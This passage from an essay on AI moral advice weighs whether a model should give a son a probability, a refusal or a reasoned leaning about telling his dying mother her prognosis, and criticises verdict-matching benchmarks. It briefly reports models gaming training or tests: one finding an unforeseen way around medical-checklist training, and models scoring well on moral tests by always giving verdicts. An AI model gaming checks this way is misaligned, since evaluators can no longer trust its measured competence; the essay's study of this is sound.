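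Naming a condition also helps when the prompt leaves out something important. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that a model can do well on standard moral tests by always giving a verdict, even if it never notices that it needs more information.

The support for these defences comes mostly from the formulas and from results on factual questions. A model trained on moral dilemmas could still find an unforeseen way around them, as happened in training on medical checklists.

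### When someone needs an answer

A serious objection to all of this is that the son has to act, and he can't turn a 60 per cent probability into telling his mother 60 per cent of the truth about her prognosis. If he asks for advice and gets a probability, he may feel that the model has left him to solve the problem alone. Friends who give good advice often say "tell her" and leave out their doubts, because a frightened person needs support more than caveats. The number may also look more exact than it is, since it could refer to a survey, a set of theories or a guess about his mother.

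The objection holds for the survey and the refusal, but it has less force against the reasoned leaning, which also recommends a course of action. The strength of a recommendation can change what the son should do, because he can't take back telling his mother but can end his silence later. If the case for telling her is overwhelming, he should tell her. If it is 60–40, he has good reason to stay silent for now and ask whether she still feels as she did, an option that a firm verdict would leave out.

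Models also differ from friends in how much authority people give them. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) notes that people tend to credit language models with moral expertise and increasingly turn to them for advice. That makes a clear answer more useful but an overconfident one more harmful, especially if a model gives the same answer to everyone with a dying parent. Dickerson and colleagues warn that models that rarely defer could push people into decisions they would otherwise have hesitated to make, and suggest showing several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies. That might suit a hospital committee better than a son at home, who would probably prefer one recommendation in plain words, with "I'm not sure of this" where it is true.

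A developer who accepts the objection would not produce better advisers by going back to scoring verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests, which often check whether a model's verdicts match people's, may be a poor guide to the moral competence an adviser needs. A model could match the majority on every dilemma in a survey and still fail to ask the son what his mother wants now.
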